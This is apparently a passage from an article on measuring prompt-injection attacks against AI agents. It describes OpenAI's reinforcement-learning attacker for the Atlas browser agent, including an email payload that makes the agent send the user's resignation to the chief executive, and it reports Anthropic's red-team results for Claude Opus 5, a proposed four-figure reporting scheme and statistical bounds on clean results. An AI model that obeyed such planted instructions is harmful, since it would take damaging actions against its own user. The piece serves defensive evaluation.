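OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. While reasoning about an attack, the attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model revises and retests the draft several times before choosing a final payload. One payload it found sits in an email. When the user asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

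An outsider with an account could watch the agent's actions but not its full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't disclose to users. OpenAI treats its own attacker's access to that reasoning as an advantage, because it wants to find weaknesses before outsiders do. It uses the successful attacks to train new versions of the agent and improve the surrounding safeguards. The extra access isn't a problem for this use, since a payload that works reveals a weakness however the attacker found it. But OpenAI gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, so outsiders can't judge how much safer the resulting update made the agent.

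### Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5

Besides the fixed attacks and the Shade attacker, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests in 129 browser environments with attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment. With extended thinking and no safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and 11 environments had at least one success. No attempts succeeded with "auto mode", which checks incoming text for injections and blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

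Anthropic calls this test adaptive but doesn't say what the red-teamers saw or whether they revised their attacks after seeing how Opus 5 responded. Earlier cards also included a bug bounty, in which outside participants attacked the latest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was still in preparation when Anthropic published the card.

| Simulated attacker | Feedback | Could an outsider get it? |
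|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic and Beam Search on Gemini | Probability of the desired tool call | Sometimes, if the provider reveals probabilities or the attacker can approximate them |
| TAP on Gemini | The model's output | Yes, on the attacker's own account |
| OpenAI's attacker on Atlas | The agent's full reasoning and actions | Actions only, on the attacker's own account |
| Shade on Claude, coding | Results from earlier models in the same scenarios | Partly: earlier models may be available, but the victim's situation is usually unknown |
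| Red-teamers on Claude, browser | Not stated | Unclear |

None of these attackers relies on what an outsider would learn from a stranger's private agent, which is often nothing.

### Four figures for four decisions

The scheme below combines the distinctions in this research and is not an established standard. A developer would measure four attack success rates on the same agent, using the same attack goals and test cases.

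| Figure | The simulated attacker | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Static set | Sends old payloads unchanged | Whether an update has reopened known weaknesses |
| Optimised open-loop | Rehearses on a surrogate, then sends fixed payloads | Whether the agent may read content from strangers, and how many compromises to expect |
| Success-only loop | Counts successes and revises payloads, without knowing the defence | How many attempts to allow, and how quickly to respond to an attack |
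| Full-feedback loop | Sees outputs, actions and detector scores, and knows the defence | Whether the agent may take irreversible actions without approval |

Suppose an email agent's four rates for unauthorised payments are 0%, 0.1%, 4% and 60%. The 0% rate alone would make the agent look safe. The 0.1% rate may be acceptable if the agent handles small sums and few strangers can reach it. The 4% rate is a reason to limit repeated messages from the same source and look for payments that follow a pattern. Given the 60% rate, the developer should require the owner's approval for large payments rather than rely on this defence alone.

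The difference between the second and third rates measures the value of feedback on success alone, but only if both attackers have the same number of attempts, the same starting payloads and the same language model. The fourth attacker has both richer feedback and knowledge of the defence, so a developer who wants to separate their effects needs another test in which the attacker has only one of them.

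The fourth rate should be the highest, because that attacker could always send the payloads from the other three tests. If it isn't, the search was poor, as in some of Google's comparisons. The developer should then report the highest rate that any attacker achieved. The developer should also run all four attackers without the defence, for comparison.

### What a result has to state

Two laboratories can report the same success rate for very different attacks. To make a result interpretable, they need to state

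- the attacker's access, including whether the test covers the bare model or the whole product
- the feedback after each attempt, given separately for rehearsal and for the real target
- the number of attempts, also given separately for rehearsal and for each test case
- what the attacker knew about the defence, the system message and the user's request
- the model that wrote the payloads, and its instructions
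- the stopping rule, and how the researchers chose the payload whose score they report
- the number of cases, and which ones count towards the rate

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat cites Promptfoo tests in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% when the attacker had several turns. The attacker model also matters, as Hofer and colleagues found when they gave TAP a weaker one.

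Readers can easily overlook which attacks a success rate counts. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic reported a 1.4% success rate for attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards actually encountered. If an agent encounters only one in ten of the payloads that attackers plant for it, the same rate means that 0.14% of planted payloads succeed. Either number can be useful if the reader knows which one it is.

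### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an attack fails in all of 36 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁶. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 8%

The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 8%, and the test can't rule out a success rate just below that.

A much lower rate can still do damage. If 10,000 agents read a payload and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attacker should expect 10 compromises. An agent with that weakness would pass all 36 trials about 96% of the time. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 independent trials with no successful attacks.

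Repeated attempts on the same case are rarely independent. In each test of Opus 5 with auto mode, the attacker made ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and all 1,290 failed. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.23% per attempt. But when one attempt fails in an environment, the next will probably fail too, so it is safer to treat each environment as one trial. That gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar environments in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

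The bound also applies only to the attack the developer tested. PIGuard stopped AgentDojo's fixed payload in all 389 cases on GPT-4o-mini, which would give an upper bound of about 0.8% if the cases were independent. AutoDojo succeeded in 28% of the same cases.
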